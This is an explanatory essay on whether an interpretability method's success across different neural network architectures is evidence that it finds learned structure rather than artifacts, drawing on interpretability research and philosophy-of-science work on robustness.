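# Generality across architectures as evidence that an interpretability method finds real structure

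## Networks, interpretability methods and the claim about generality

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what a neural network computes and how. Its methods take a network, or the numbers inside it, and produce something a person can read, such as a picture, a score or a list of concepts. It is often hard to tell whether this output describes the network correctly. Some researchers are reassured by generality. If a method gives sensible results on networks of several different designs, they think the results are less likely to come from a quirk of one design. How much this should reassure them depends on details of how networks and methods work.

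### Neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. The calculation runs in layers. In one of the simplest kinds of layer, the network multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of numbers W, adds another list b, and sets every negative result to zero:

h = max(0, Wx + b)

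The entries of W and b are the network's weights, which are the same for every input. The entries of h are activations, the internal values the network computes while processing an input. They vary with the input and feed into the next layer.

Training sets the weights. They usually start out random. A training program then runs the network on a great many examples, measures how wrong each output is, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a language model the examples are texts, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

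P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

so a network that predicts single tokens well is also a good model of entire texts. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Developers design the training process, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it.

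Developers choose a network's architecture, which is its design before training. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and applies the same weights at every position. A transformer, the architecture of most large language models, uses an operation called attention, which lets the calculation at each token draw on other tokens, weighted by computed scores. A state space model reads a sequence in order and carries information forward in a running state of fixed size. A model family is a set of models from one developer or project, and different families can share an architecture. Llama and Pythia are separate families, but both consist of transformers, so a method that works on both has worked on only one architecture.

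Some parts of one architecture have no counterpart in another. A transformer has attention heads, units that each move information between tokens in their own way. It also has a residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that the layers read from and add to. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, a page of short notes on the forum LessWrong, the interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim compares the residual stream to a shared memory. A finding about the third attention head in layer five can't be translated directly into the terms of a convolutional network.

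### Four kinds of method

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for the output. The researcher supplies a network, an input such as a photograph, and an output to explain, such as the score for "dog", and gets back an image of the same shape as the photograph, bright where the pixels mattered. One way to compute the map is to measure how fast the score y changes when pixel xᵢ changes slightly, which gives the pixel a value of |∂y/∂xᵢ|. This requires access to the inside of the network. Another way is to cover or alter one patch at a time and record how much the score changes, which only requires running the network.

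To train a probe, a researcher collects a network's activations on many inputs, labels each input for some property, such as whether a sentence is true, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. This gives an accuracy figure and, for the usual linear probe, a direction in the space of activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The direction can also mislead, as Heimersheim explains with an example from a paper on how language models represent truth. In the example, activations for true and false sentences differ by a shift along a "truth" direction, and both groups also vary along an irrelevant direction that is not at right angles to it. The classifier that best separates the groups has to ignore the irrelevant variation, so its direction differs from the truth direction. Subtracting one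 group's average activation from the other's recovers the truth direction exactly, at least in this idealised case, although it makes a worse classifier.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that takes in a list of activations h and tries to rewrite it as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. In a common version,

z = max(0, Ah + a),  ĥ = Dz + d

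where each entry of z says how strongly one direction is present, and the columns of D are the directions themselves, which researchers call latents. Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards h and penalises the SAE for having many non-zero entries in z. There are usually far more latents than activations: the SAEs that Heimersheim examined for Pythia-70M, a small language model, had about 4,000 or 16,000 latents for 512 activations. The reason for such large sets is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions as long as few of them are active at once. After training, a person (or another model) reads the texts on which a latent is most active and gives it a name.

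In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. For example, one might run a language model on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and on a matching sentence about a tennis player, then copy the activations at Jordan's name into the run on the tennis sentence. If the prediction changes from tennis to basketball, the copied activations carried the information that decided the answer. By repeating this across many parts of a network, researchers try to isolate a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out one task.

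### The missing answer key

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing the hypotheses. Testing is difficult because there is usually no known correct answer to compare a hypothesis with. Researchers can test an image classifier on photographs with correct labels, but to test an explanation of the classifier in the same way, they would need a correct account of its computation. If they had that account, they would have little need for the explanation. Jessica Rumbelow, another interpretability researcher, discusses this in a post titled "The Ground Truth Problem".

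Human intuition about how a task ought to be done is a poor standard for judging an interpretability method. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that had learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic. A person would add in the ordinary way, with carries. The network had learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. If they had judged a method by whether it found the carries, they would have rejected a correct one.

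An explanation that reads well may still be incomplete or wrong. Heimersheim worries that the inputs to which a neuron responds most strongly give "a plausible but incomplete story" about what it does. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar problem with maps of the features inside language models. A feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams mapping the same model also reported different results, so at least some of those results must have depended on something besides the model.

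A good reconstruction score, taken alone, is weak evidence that an SAE has the right picture of a network's activations. SAEs often account for more than 90% of the variance in activations, and Heimersheim at first took this as fairly solid evidence that activations really are sums of a few concepts. As a check, Heimersheim ran k-means clustering on the activations of Pythia-70M. This much cruder method sorts the activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average, without using sums of concepts. It accounted for 72 to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. Heimersheim called this evidence neither for nor against SAEs, which seems right.

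SAEs do worse on other measures. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of an SAE that had 16 million latents, the model's predictions fell to the level one would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same review reports that SAEs trained on general text tend to lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations have one. Both kinds can be trained on the same network, so the difference comes from the training texts. Researchers had hoped that SAEs would find the basic units of a network's computation, which should not depend on the texts used to train the SAE.

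One partial remedy is to build or train small networks whose mechanism is already known and see whether a method recovers it. But a method that works on a small network may fail on a large language model, and Heimersheim lists as an open question whether the features that SAEs find are the ones the model itself uses. Without a direct way to check the answers, researchers look for indirect signs that a method is sound, and some have proposed generality as one.

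### The claim

The clearest statements of the idea come from an exchange on Heimersheim's page. Heimersheim had heard people argue that researchers should develop methods that apply to any architecture. According to the reply, this would be "a nice-to-have, and maybe a sign that a method is principled", but the criterion doesn't matter in itself, chiefly because the hard part will be understanding any fluent language model for the first time.

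One commenter agreed but also gave a reason for the concession about principled methods. The commenter wrote that, at scale, different architectures trained on the same data seem to converge to some extent on similar algorithms. The commenter wants to understand those algorithms, whatever architecture they run on. So if someone can formulate a method in mostly architecture-independent terms, that is a "weakly promising sign" that it finds the structure of the learned algorithm rather than the structure of one architecture's implementation.

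Different architectures can implement the same algorithm in different ways. Suppose a rare two-token surname appears early in a text and its first token later appears again. A good predictor should predict the second token. Transformers can do this with induction heads, which are attention heads that attend back to the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it. A state space model without attention would have to use its running state instead. Both models would implement the algorithm "find what came next last time and repeat it". Researchers using a method that can only describe heads might mistake a fact about heads for a fact about the algorithm. A method that never mentions heads prevents that particular mistake, though researchers could still make others.

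The argument depends on the premise about convergence. If a transformer and a state space model solved the same task in unrelated ways, there would be no common algorithm for a method to find, and success on both would need another explanation. The premise therefore needs independent evidence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), for instance, argues that models' internal representations grow more alike as they train on more data and more tasks.

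The commenter's focus on how a method is formulated also matters, because a method can be much less general in practice than its definition suggests. One can judge the formulation by reading the definition, before anyone has run the method on a second architecture. An SAE, for example, is defined only in terms of a list of activations, which every neural network has. Yet Sharkey and colleagues list among the limitations of SAEs that they do not apply straightforwardly to all architectures. In a transformer, a representation may be spread over several attention heads or layers, and it is not obvious how an SAE should decompose it.

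### The practical wish for methods that transfer

People also want general methods so that their tools will keep working, a reason unrelated to evidence. In a 2022 post, "Why I'm Working On Model Agnostic Interpretability", Rumbelow worried that the first dangerously capable AI might not be a successor to the GPT models. It might have an architecture to which existing interpretability methods do not transfer, which would make much excellent work irrelevant.

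Rumbelow used "model agnostic" to mean methods that treat the system as a black box, changing the input and watching the output. The patch-covering version of a saliency map is an example. Such a method would work on a neural network, on a set of water-filled pipes, or on a human in a box with instructions. The argument for working on these methods depended on how hard it is to adapt architecture-specific methods to a new architecture, and on how likely a large enough change of architecture is. Rumbelow guessed that adaptation is non-trivial even between fairly similar networks, was quite uncertain about the likelihood of a change, and concluded that there was "a moderately strong case" for putting some resources into the work.

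One commenter saw no reason why a method must ignore a system's insides to apply to new architectures, and expected that alignment would need methods that look inside and still generalise. Another doubted this, arguing that looking inside means assuming something specific about what is there. A third asked how black-box methods could capture a network's overall behaviour, and imagined a dolphin classifier that relies on background colour when the animal is in water and on its shape otherwise. Someone who tested it only on pictures of dolphins in water might never discover that it also uses shape.

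Heimersheim has answered a similar question about larger models rather than new architectures. The question was how one could know that a method that works on several generations of GPT models will work on the next, especially if that model starts using concepts no human has. Heimersheim answered that methods such as SAEs take no human concepts as input. They assume some mathematical regularity in the network, and if that regularity has held for four generations, it would be a coincidence for it to fail just when the concepts become alien. Methods that start from human concepts, as many probes do, would probably break at that point.

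These are forecasts about usefulness, and they can be true or false independently of the claim about evidence. A method that reads attention heads might describe transformers correctly and be useless for whatever replaces them. Conversely, Rumbelow's black-box methods apply to every architecture because they are defined only in terms of inputs and outputs, so they would produce a map for the water pipes as readily as for a trained network. This generality is useful to anyone who expects new architectures, but it follows from the definition, so it isn't evidence that the maps are correct.

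## What "generality", "real structure" and "artifact" mean

People call an interpretability method general for at least three reasons. It may run on many network architectures (breadth of application). Its definition may avoid parts that only some architectures have, such as attention heads (neutral definition). Or researchers who use it may reach the same finding in every architecture they try (agreement of findings). Breadth and neutrality are properties of the method, and researchers can often establish them without learning anything about a particular network. Only agreement can depend on what the networks have learned.

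### How the three senses come apart

Black-box methods automatically have breadth and a neutral definition, but their findings can still disagree. If one dog classifier relies on ears and another on the grass that dogs tend to stand on, a researcher who covers patches of the same photograph will get a different map for each classifier. Findings can also agree without a general method, for example if one researcher finds an algorithm in a transformer by studying its attention heads and another finds the same algorithm in a state space model by other means.

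The commenter on Rumbelow's post doubted that a method could look inside a network and still be general, and concluded that maximally general insights require a black box. Another reply was that we already have completely general descriptions of computation, since anyone can describe any model as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. People rarely do so because it is very hard to say anything useful about Turing machines in general. No procedure can even tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop.

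Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe something similar for neural networks. Every network, whatever its architecture, has what they call the straightforward explanation, a complete record of the calculation from an input x to the output f(x). This record is exact and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. Breadth and neutrality are therefore easy to achieve in an explanation that conveys little. A method that examines a network's internals can explain more by assuming something that many architectures share, such as layers of activations, while leaving open what those layers do.

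Activation patching is a method of this kind, and Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, applied a version of it to seven architectures. They trained small models on associative recall, in which the model reads key-value pairs, then sees one key again and has to supply its value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3. The researchers corrupted the relevant key in the text so that the model could no longer answer. They then restored the original activations at one position in the input to the second layer and checked whether the answer came back. If restoring them at the value (the 3) was enough, the model had already stored the key with its value there, which indicates induction. If the answer came back only when they restored the activations at the final key, the first layer had already retrieved the answer directly.

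At the largest size, the transformer gave the correct answer a probability of 100%, and restoring the activations at the value recovered all of it. Based alternates a form of attention that takes less compute with short convolutions, which mix each token's activations with those of the few tokens before it. Its probability was 98.5%, and restoring the value again recovered all of it. Mamba, a state space model, reached 90%, but restoring the value left it at 5%, while restoring the final key recovered the full 90%. DeltaNet and Hyena also retrieved directly, although Hyena did the task badly, and the remaining two architectures failed to learn it. The method had breadth and a largely neutral definition, and it found different mechanisms in different architectures. This counts in its favour, because a method that gave the same answer for every network would be of little use.

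Arora and colleagues then repeated the procedure on the short convolutions inside Mamba's layers. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had noticeably learned the task, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the next key in the sequence. That is an odd place to put the information, but the model still associates first and retrieves afterwards. This fits the researchers' definition of induction, so they concluded that Mamba does induction too.

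Whether the architectures agree therefore depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. The successful models share a goal. Attention, Based and Mamba also share an algorithm if "associate, then retrieve" is enough detail, but not if the algorithm must specify the layer and token where this happens. The researchers found the similarity by intervening on a part that standard transformers lack. If they had studied only the parts common to all seven architectures, they would have reported just a difference.

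### Changes of architecture and smaller changes

Agreement between networks is stronger evidence when the networks differ more. Retraining the same network from a different random seed changes the initial weights, so a finding that survives probably doesn't depend on them. Trying a different size tests whether the finding depends on scale. A different model family usually brings different training texts and a different training recipe, but often the same architecture, since transformers still dominate language modelling, as Arora and colleagues note. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied SAEs on trained and untrained Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a hundredfold range of sizes within one family and one architecture.

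*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a standard transformer, a linear recurrent network (which, like a state space model, carries a running state) and a hybrid of the two. One task is to follow a series of updates and give the final value. Another is to fetch a single entry from a long list. A third combines them by requiring the model to follow updates to a set of pointers and then use a pointer to look up an entry. A theorem in the paper predicts that hybrids can express a solution to the combined task while transformers and recurrent networks cannot, given standard conjectures in complexity theory. Unlike a change of seed, a change of architecture like this alters which algorithms a network can learn.

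Architectures differ by degree. The seven designs that Arora and colleagues compared share the same backbone and differ mainly in the component that moves information between tokens, although Mamba also lacks a kind of layer that the others have. A convolutional network for images differs from all seven much more than they differ from one another. Listing the differences between two networks is therefore more informative than counting architectures.

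An architecture also doesn't always use the same mechanism. Without its short convolutions, Mamba failed at associative recall. But it did learn a related task in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, using two-layer induction much like a transformer's. Comparing Mamba with a transformer on only one of these tasks could therefore give the wrong idea of how the two architectures differ.

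### Learned structure

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility. A system has structure if describing the process behind it takes fewer bits than recording the observations. A swinging pendulum has structure because an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of positions. This works as a general definition, but it is too broad for judging interpretability methods, because the activations of an untrained network may also be compressible. Two further conditions narrow it.

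The first is that training put the structure there. A network's activations depend on its architecture, its input and its weights, and training changes only the weights. The natural control is therefore to apply the same method to the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical practice in the field, gives the example of probes that detect a word's part of speech. Much of this information can already be read from the numbers that represent each token at the network's input, and it survives a pass through random layers. A probe may therefore beat random guessing without finding anything that the trained layers computed. For this reason, the paper focuses on how much better the method does on the trained network than on the random one.

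The other condition is that the network uses the structure. To say when activations h represent a property Z of the input, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, which one can measure as

I(h; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The model must also use this information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. Finally, it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Take the property of being written in French. If someone copies the relevant activations from a French sentence into a run on an English one, the model should become more likely to treat the English sentence as French.

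An accurate probe shows only that the first of these criteria is met. Testing the other two requires interventions on the network. For the claim about generality, learned structure means organisation in a network's computation that training produced and that the network's outputs depend on.

### One true algorithm or a useful description

This definition leaves open whether the structure has a single correct account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it does. They are realists in the philosophy of science sense, meaning they hold that successful theories describe real things. In their view, a trained network that generalises contains its own explanation, which they call the ur-explanation, and the researcher's job is to extract it. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. To be explanatorily faithful, it must also predict the network's activations at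 each layer, so that its steps match the network's.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for realism by extending the no-miracles argument of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that the success of scientific theories at predicting new phenomena would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. They first apply this reasoning to networks themselves. Networks predict new data extremely well, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. It would be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation predicted the activations layer after layer and held up under interventions without roughly matching what the network does.

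The second application is the weaker one, because it assumes that a wrong explanation would fail the same tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* disputes this for many common methods, on the ground that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Its own position is pragmatist. It treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that answers chosen questions about the network, and scores the explanation e by its average error:

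L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. A researcher has to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation to allow and the measure of error. The paper holds that no choice is right for every purpose, but that once someone has made it, the network itself settles which explanations score best.

Pragmatism allows explanations that correspond to nothing inside the network. LIME, a black-box method, builds a second, simpler model that approximates the original and shows which features of the input mattered. In *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Will Fleisher defends such methods with an account based on human understanding. A pragmatist can accept LIME's simple model as a good explanation if it answers someone's questions, whereas a realist would call it behaviourally faithful at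 most.

Realists and pragmatists disagree less than their names suggest. On the realist side, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what the reader wants to use it for and how much precision that use requires. The pragmatists say that people can accept their argument without rejecting realism, but that a realist needs evidence that singles out one explanation.

Realism is in tension with generality, however. An explanation that has to match one network layer by layer may not fit another. The two-layer account of how a transformer does associative recall is false of Mamba, which does it in one layer. "Associate, then retrieve" is true of both, but only because it leaves out the layers. A pragmatist can use whichever account answers the question at hand. A realist who takes agreement across architectures as a sign of the true algorithm has to explain why the coarser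 account describes it better. They might answer that the coarse account describes what training was selecting for, while the choice of layer is incidental. That seems plausible for associative recall, where almost any solution would have to work this way, but less obviously so for tasks that a network could solve in many ways.

### Where artifacts come from

An artifact is a result produced by something other than learned structure. In the best-known example, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis picked out parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Artifacts in interpretability have at least four sources, and more than one can contribute to the same result.

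Some artifacts come from the architecture. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small untrained network and found that the outputs were fairly sparse (few directions accounted for each output) even when the inputs had no sparse structure. Someone who looked only at the outputs might have mistaken this sparsity for something the network had learned.

Artifacts can also come from the input data. Language is itself sparse, since most concepts are absent from most sentences. Heap and colleagues give the example of "serendipitous", a concept that rarely comes up, and contrast it with chess, where a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. So a method that looks for rare, separate concepts may do well on text because the text is sparse.

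The conclusion can also be built into the method's assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that training an SAE assumes that the network's features are directions in activation space and that few are active at once. Some SAEs keep only the strongest latents for each input, which adds the assumption that weakly active features seldom matter. An SAE will return a list of latents whether or not these assumptions hold. The main sign that they are badly wrong will be a poor fit, which is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report how much error remains even in the best explanation their method allows.

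Finally, scoring can produce artifacts. The salmon result came from running many statistical tests without correcting for their number. If a researcher tests 200 directions in an untrained network for a link with positive film reviews, and counts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about ten will pass even if none has a real link. A score can also measure the wrong thing. In one common scheme, a language model uses a description of a latent to predict which tokens activate it. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it can score well without reflecting any interesting computation.

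Changing the architecture directly tests for only the first of these sources. If a researcher moves from a transformer to Mamba but keeps the same texts, the same kind of SAE and the same scoring, the other three sources remain.

### An untrained network with sparse activations

The definitions are hardest to apply when a method correctly describes something the network never learned. Heap and colleagues show with a short calculation how this can happen. Suppose each input x is a mixture of many features, only a few of which are strongly present at once. Let z list the strengths of the features, let the columns of a matrix D give each feature's direction, and let ε be a little noise:

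x = Dz + ε

An untrained layer multiplies x by a matrix of random weights W, which gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The result has the same form as the input. The same few features are present, and only their directions and the noise have changed. Unless W maps different directions to nearly the same one, an SAE that could find the features in x has a good chance of finding them in Wx. In a language model, z can be just a record of which token is present, with one non-zero entry out of tens of thousands.

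Heap and colleagues grant that one could say the SAE is not wrong about this network. An untrained network still performs a basic computation, which includes preserving the sparse structure of its input, and the SAE may describe that computation faithfully. The outputs also depend on the structure, in the sense that altering Wx would alter what the later layers produce. But training did not create the structure, and removing it could not make the network worse at its task, because the network has no skill at the task.

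The SAE can accurately describe an untrained network's activations as sums of a few directions, but the usual conclusion, that the network has learned these features, is false. The result is an artifact relative to that conclusion. If the random layers only preserve the sparsity of the text, the artifact comes from the input data. If they create or amplify sparsity, as they did to some extent in the experiments on artificial data, it comes at least partly from the architecture. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more in transformers.

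The same calculation applies to trained weights, so some of the latents an SAE finds in a trained network may also be inherited from the text. Like transformers, convolutional networks and state space models multiply their inputs by weight matrices, so sparse structure in the data could pass through them in much the same way. If SAEs trained on several architectures found similar latents, this inherited structure could explain at least part of the agreement.

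## When agreement is evidence

Scientists in other fields also have to interpret agreement between several methods or cases. They may infer that a result is probably true because several independent methods or cases support it, which philosophers of science call a robustness argument. Philosophers have also studied how this inference fails, and most of the failures occur because the methods or cases are not independent.

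### Models, instruments and independent routes

The modern discussion of agreement as evidence began in population biology. A faithful model of a few interacting species might take 100 equations with hundreds of parameters, and biologists could neither solve the equations nor measure all the parameters. They had to simplify, but then they couldn't easily tell whether a result came from the biology or from the simplification. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on any one simplification.

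One example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they come to live in a wide range of conditions. Levins derived it from one model with two kinds of environment and another with a continuous range. Neither included genetics, so Levins added a third model with a single gene in two variants, which also supported the claim.

The same paper also describes an agreement that Levins did not trust. The claim was that species with a high growth rate r have smaller average populations. It follows from a standard equation for the size x of a population in an environment that can support K individuals:

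dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Another biologist had derived the same claim from a different model, of many predators and prey. But Levins traced the agreement to a flaw the two models shared in how they use r. A high r makes a small population grow faster, as intended, but it also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had meant to assume. The claim was also fragile because it could change when predators from outside the model were added. If they remove a share p of the population, which subtracts px from the right-hand side, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

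The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea from models to anything scientists detect, measure or derive. *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (Wimsatt, 1994) calls a thing robust if people have access to it in a variety of independent ways, and uses robustness as the working criterion for telling real things from artifacts. The justification is that the chance of several independent checks all being wrong is the product of their separate chances of being wrong. Even mediocre checks can therefore be reliable in combination. Three independent checks that are each wrong 20% of the time will all be wrong only 0.8% of the time.

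Wimsatt warned that checks that look physically independent can still go wrong together, and that this is often hard to notice. For example, designers of new IQ tests chose questions partly because the answers agreed with older tests, so later agreement between the old and new tests was poor evidence that either measured intelligence. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake by adjusting a new method until its output on a familiar network resembles that of an established method, then counting the resemblance as confirmation.

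The best-known example of a successful robustness argument comes from Hacking's *Microscopes*, a chapter of a 1983 book on the philosophy of experiment. Under a low-powered electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dots called dense bodies, which could have been artifacts of the microscope. Researchers fixed slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. They photographed the slices with the electron microscope, then looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which records light that the specimen re-emits. The dots appeared in the same places in both. Hacking called the two processes "essentially unrelated chunks of physics" and thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same pattern of artifacts. Richard Skaer, who ran the experiment, had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts but gave up the idea within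 five minutes of examining the pictures.

Skaer examined the same specimen with different instruments. The usual claim about interpretability rests on applying one method to different architectures, such as a transformer and a convolutional network, which is more like looking at ten kinds of cell through one microscope. That would show whether the dots are peculiar to platelets, but it couldn't rule out a speck of dirt on the lens, which would appear in all ten pictures.

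### The argument in numbered steps

Applied to interpretability, the argument runs as follows:

1. A method succeeds on several architectures.
2. If its finding were an artifact, the finding would probably not survive the change of architecture.
3. If its finding reflected learned structure, it probably would survive.
4. So the method's success favours learned structure over an artifact.

"Success" has to mean agreement on a specific finding, such as "this network associates first and retrieves afterwards", and not just breadth of application.

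Step 4 follows from the earlier steps, since evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, but steps 2 and 3 are open to doubt. Step 3, the premise about convergence, needs evidence of its own. Step 2 is plausible for artifacts that come from the architecture, but much less so for other kinds, because researchers usually carry the sources of those artifacts over to the next network.

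### Conditional independence

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two things people mean by independent evidence. Lines of evidence are ontically independent if they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories, as Hacking's two microscopes do. Many philosophers have assumed that this is enough. Stegenga and Menon show that it isn't, and offer a stricter condition, conditional probabilistic independence. For a hypothesis H and two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂, it requires that

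- (i) P(H | E₁) > P(H)
- (ii) P(H | E₂) > P(H)
- (iii) P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)
- (iv) P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H)

The first two lines require each piece of evidence to support H separately. The other two require that, once we know whether H is true, learning one piece of evidence tells us nothing more about the other. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, LR(E) = P(E | H) / P(E | not H), and multiplying the prior odds on H by this ratio gives the new odds. Under the four conditions, the ratios multiply:

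LR(E₁ and E₂) = LR(E₁) × LR(E₂)

Both ratios exceed one, so the two pieces of evidence together always support H more than either does alone.

Without these conditions, two pieces of evidence that each support a hypothesis can count against it when combined. In an example from Stegenga and Menon, a detective has a list of murder suspects, half of them from the town of La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each trait among the others, so each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower that probability from a half to a third. The hair and blood tests share no questionable assumptions, so the evidence is ontically independent, yet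 anyone who just adds it up will be misled. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't claim that such cases are common in science.

Dependence between methods is a more familiar problem. Philosophers speak of pseudorobustness when lines of evidence agree but share a source of error. The standard example is the mesosome, an unfamiliar structure that cell biologists saw inside bacteria with electron microscopes in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1960 the biologist Fitz-James named it and suggested that it was an organelle in many kinds of bacteria. Fitz-James had used several techniques for fixing the bacteria, had seen mesosomes with both light and electron microscopes, and claimed to have seen them in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists later purified mesosomes from several species and tried to work out what they were for. Most biologists eventually concluded that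 mesosomes were artifacts, partly because of new ways of fixing bacteria. Fitz-James's lines of evidence had all relied on the same technique for preparing the samples.

Wimsatt, drawing on the work of the philosopher Sylvia Culp, reports that by the mid-1980s biologists had virtually a recipe book for producing or avoiding mesosomes, and strong evidence that they were folds in the cell membrane caused by the preparation. On Culp's reading, robustness worked in the end, because independent evidence that mesosomes were an artifact kept accumulating, while evidence that they were an organelle did not. Another philosopher, Robert Hudson, has argued that the biologists relied less on the agreement of diverse evidence than on a single technique they considered more reliable.

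On either reading, studying more species did not expose the error. In the argument about interpretability, the species correspond to architectures and the preparation to the method. A biologist who found mesosomes in a fifth species using the same preparation would have learned that the preparation affects that species too.

A conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it depends on the same weak step. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another is DNA. Critics pointed out that all six relied on the same purified sample, in which up to 5% protein could have gone undetected. This made the agreement weaker evidence than it looked, and Stegenga and Menon call the case a paradigm of pseudorobustness. Biologists now accept the conclusion nonetheless.

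Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two methods rest on entirely separate theories, but they see no problem with a shared theory as well established as wave optics. By this standard, interpretability methods can all assume ordinary arithmetic, but a comparison is weaker if every result in it depends on the assumptions behind SAEs, which researchers still dispute.

### Can agreement confirm anything by itself?

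In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober published an influential critique of Levins. *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins, 1993) restates their central argument in three cases. If we know that one of several models is true, and all of them imply a result, the result is true. If we know that every model is false, their agreement doesn't make the result true. And if we don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement proves nothing. According to *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2006), Orzack and Sober concluded that relying on agreement among models is a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only under unusual circumstances.

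Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, illustrate the problem with a well-known model of segregation, in which people on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Suppose a result holds however far people can see across the board. This supports a claim about real cities only if we have reason to think that one version of the model describes a real city correctly. If every version is unrealistic in some other way, varying how far people see won't reveal it.

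Levins replied that useful models are neither simply true nor simply false. Each has a core C, which the modeller believes or wants to test, and a variable part V, added for convenience. If C combined with each of V₁, V₂ and so on implies the result R, and the Vs cover all the plausible alternatives, then C alone implies R. If they cover only some, we can still be more confident that it does. We still need observation to choose the core and to test what follows from it.

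The reply is a good defence of Levins, but it also shows how little the argument about architectures can establish. In that argument, the architecture varies, but the method, the scoring and often the input data stay the same, as does the learned algorithm if the networks share one. By Levins's reasoning, agreement suggests that the finding depends on something that stays the same, but it can't show which thing.

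In *Robustness and Reality*, Eronen defends robustness by separating derivational robustness, where several models imply the same result, from multiple accessibility, Wimsatt's idea that scientists can detect, measure or produce a thing in several independent ways. Orzack and Sober object to derivational robustness because one can derive a result from ten models without making an observation. Their objection doesn't apply to multiple accessibility, which typically involves observations.

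Eronen also argues, more modestly than Wimsatt sometimes seems to, that robustness justifies a scientific community in believing that something is real, and that this justification comes in degrees and can change. In the late 1960s, two neuroscientists recorded from hundreds of cells in the cat retina and found three that responded steadily to the overall level of light. They thought it risky to call these a separate type. Decades later, other researchers used staining, electrical recording and genetic experiments to identify light-sensitive cells in the mammalian retina with very similar properties. The three early cells were very probably of this type. Such cells already existed in the 1960s, but the scientific community didn't have good grounds for believing in them until the later work.

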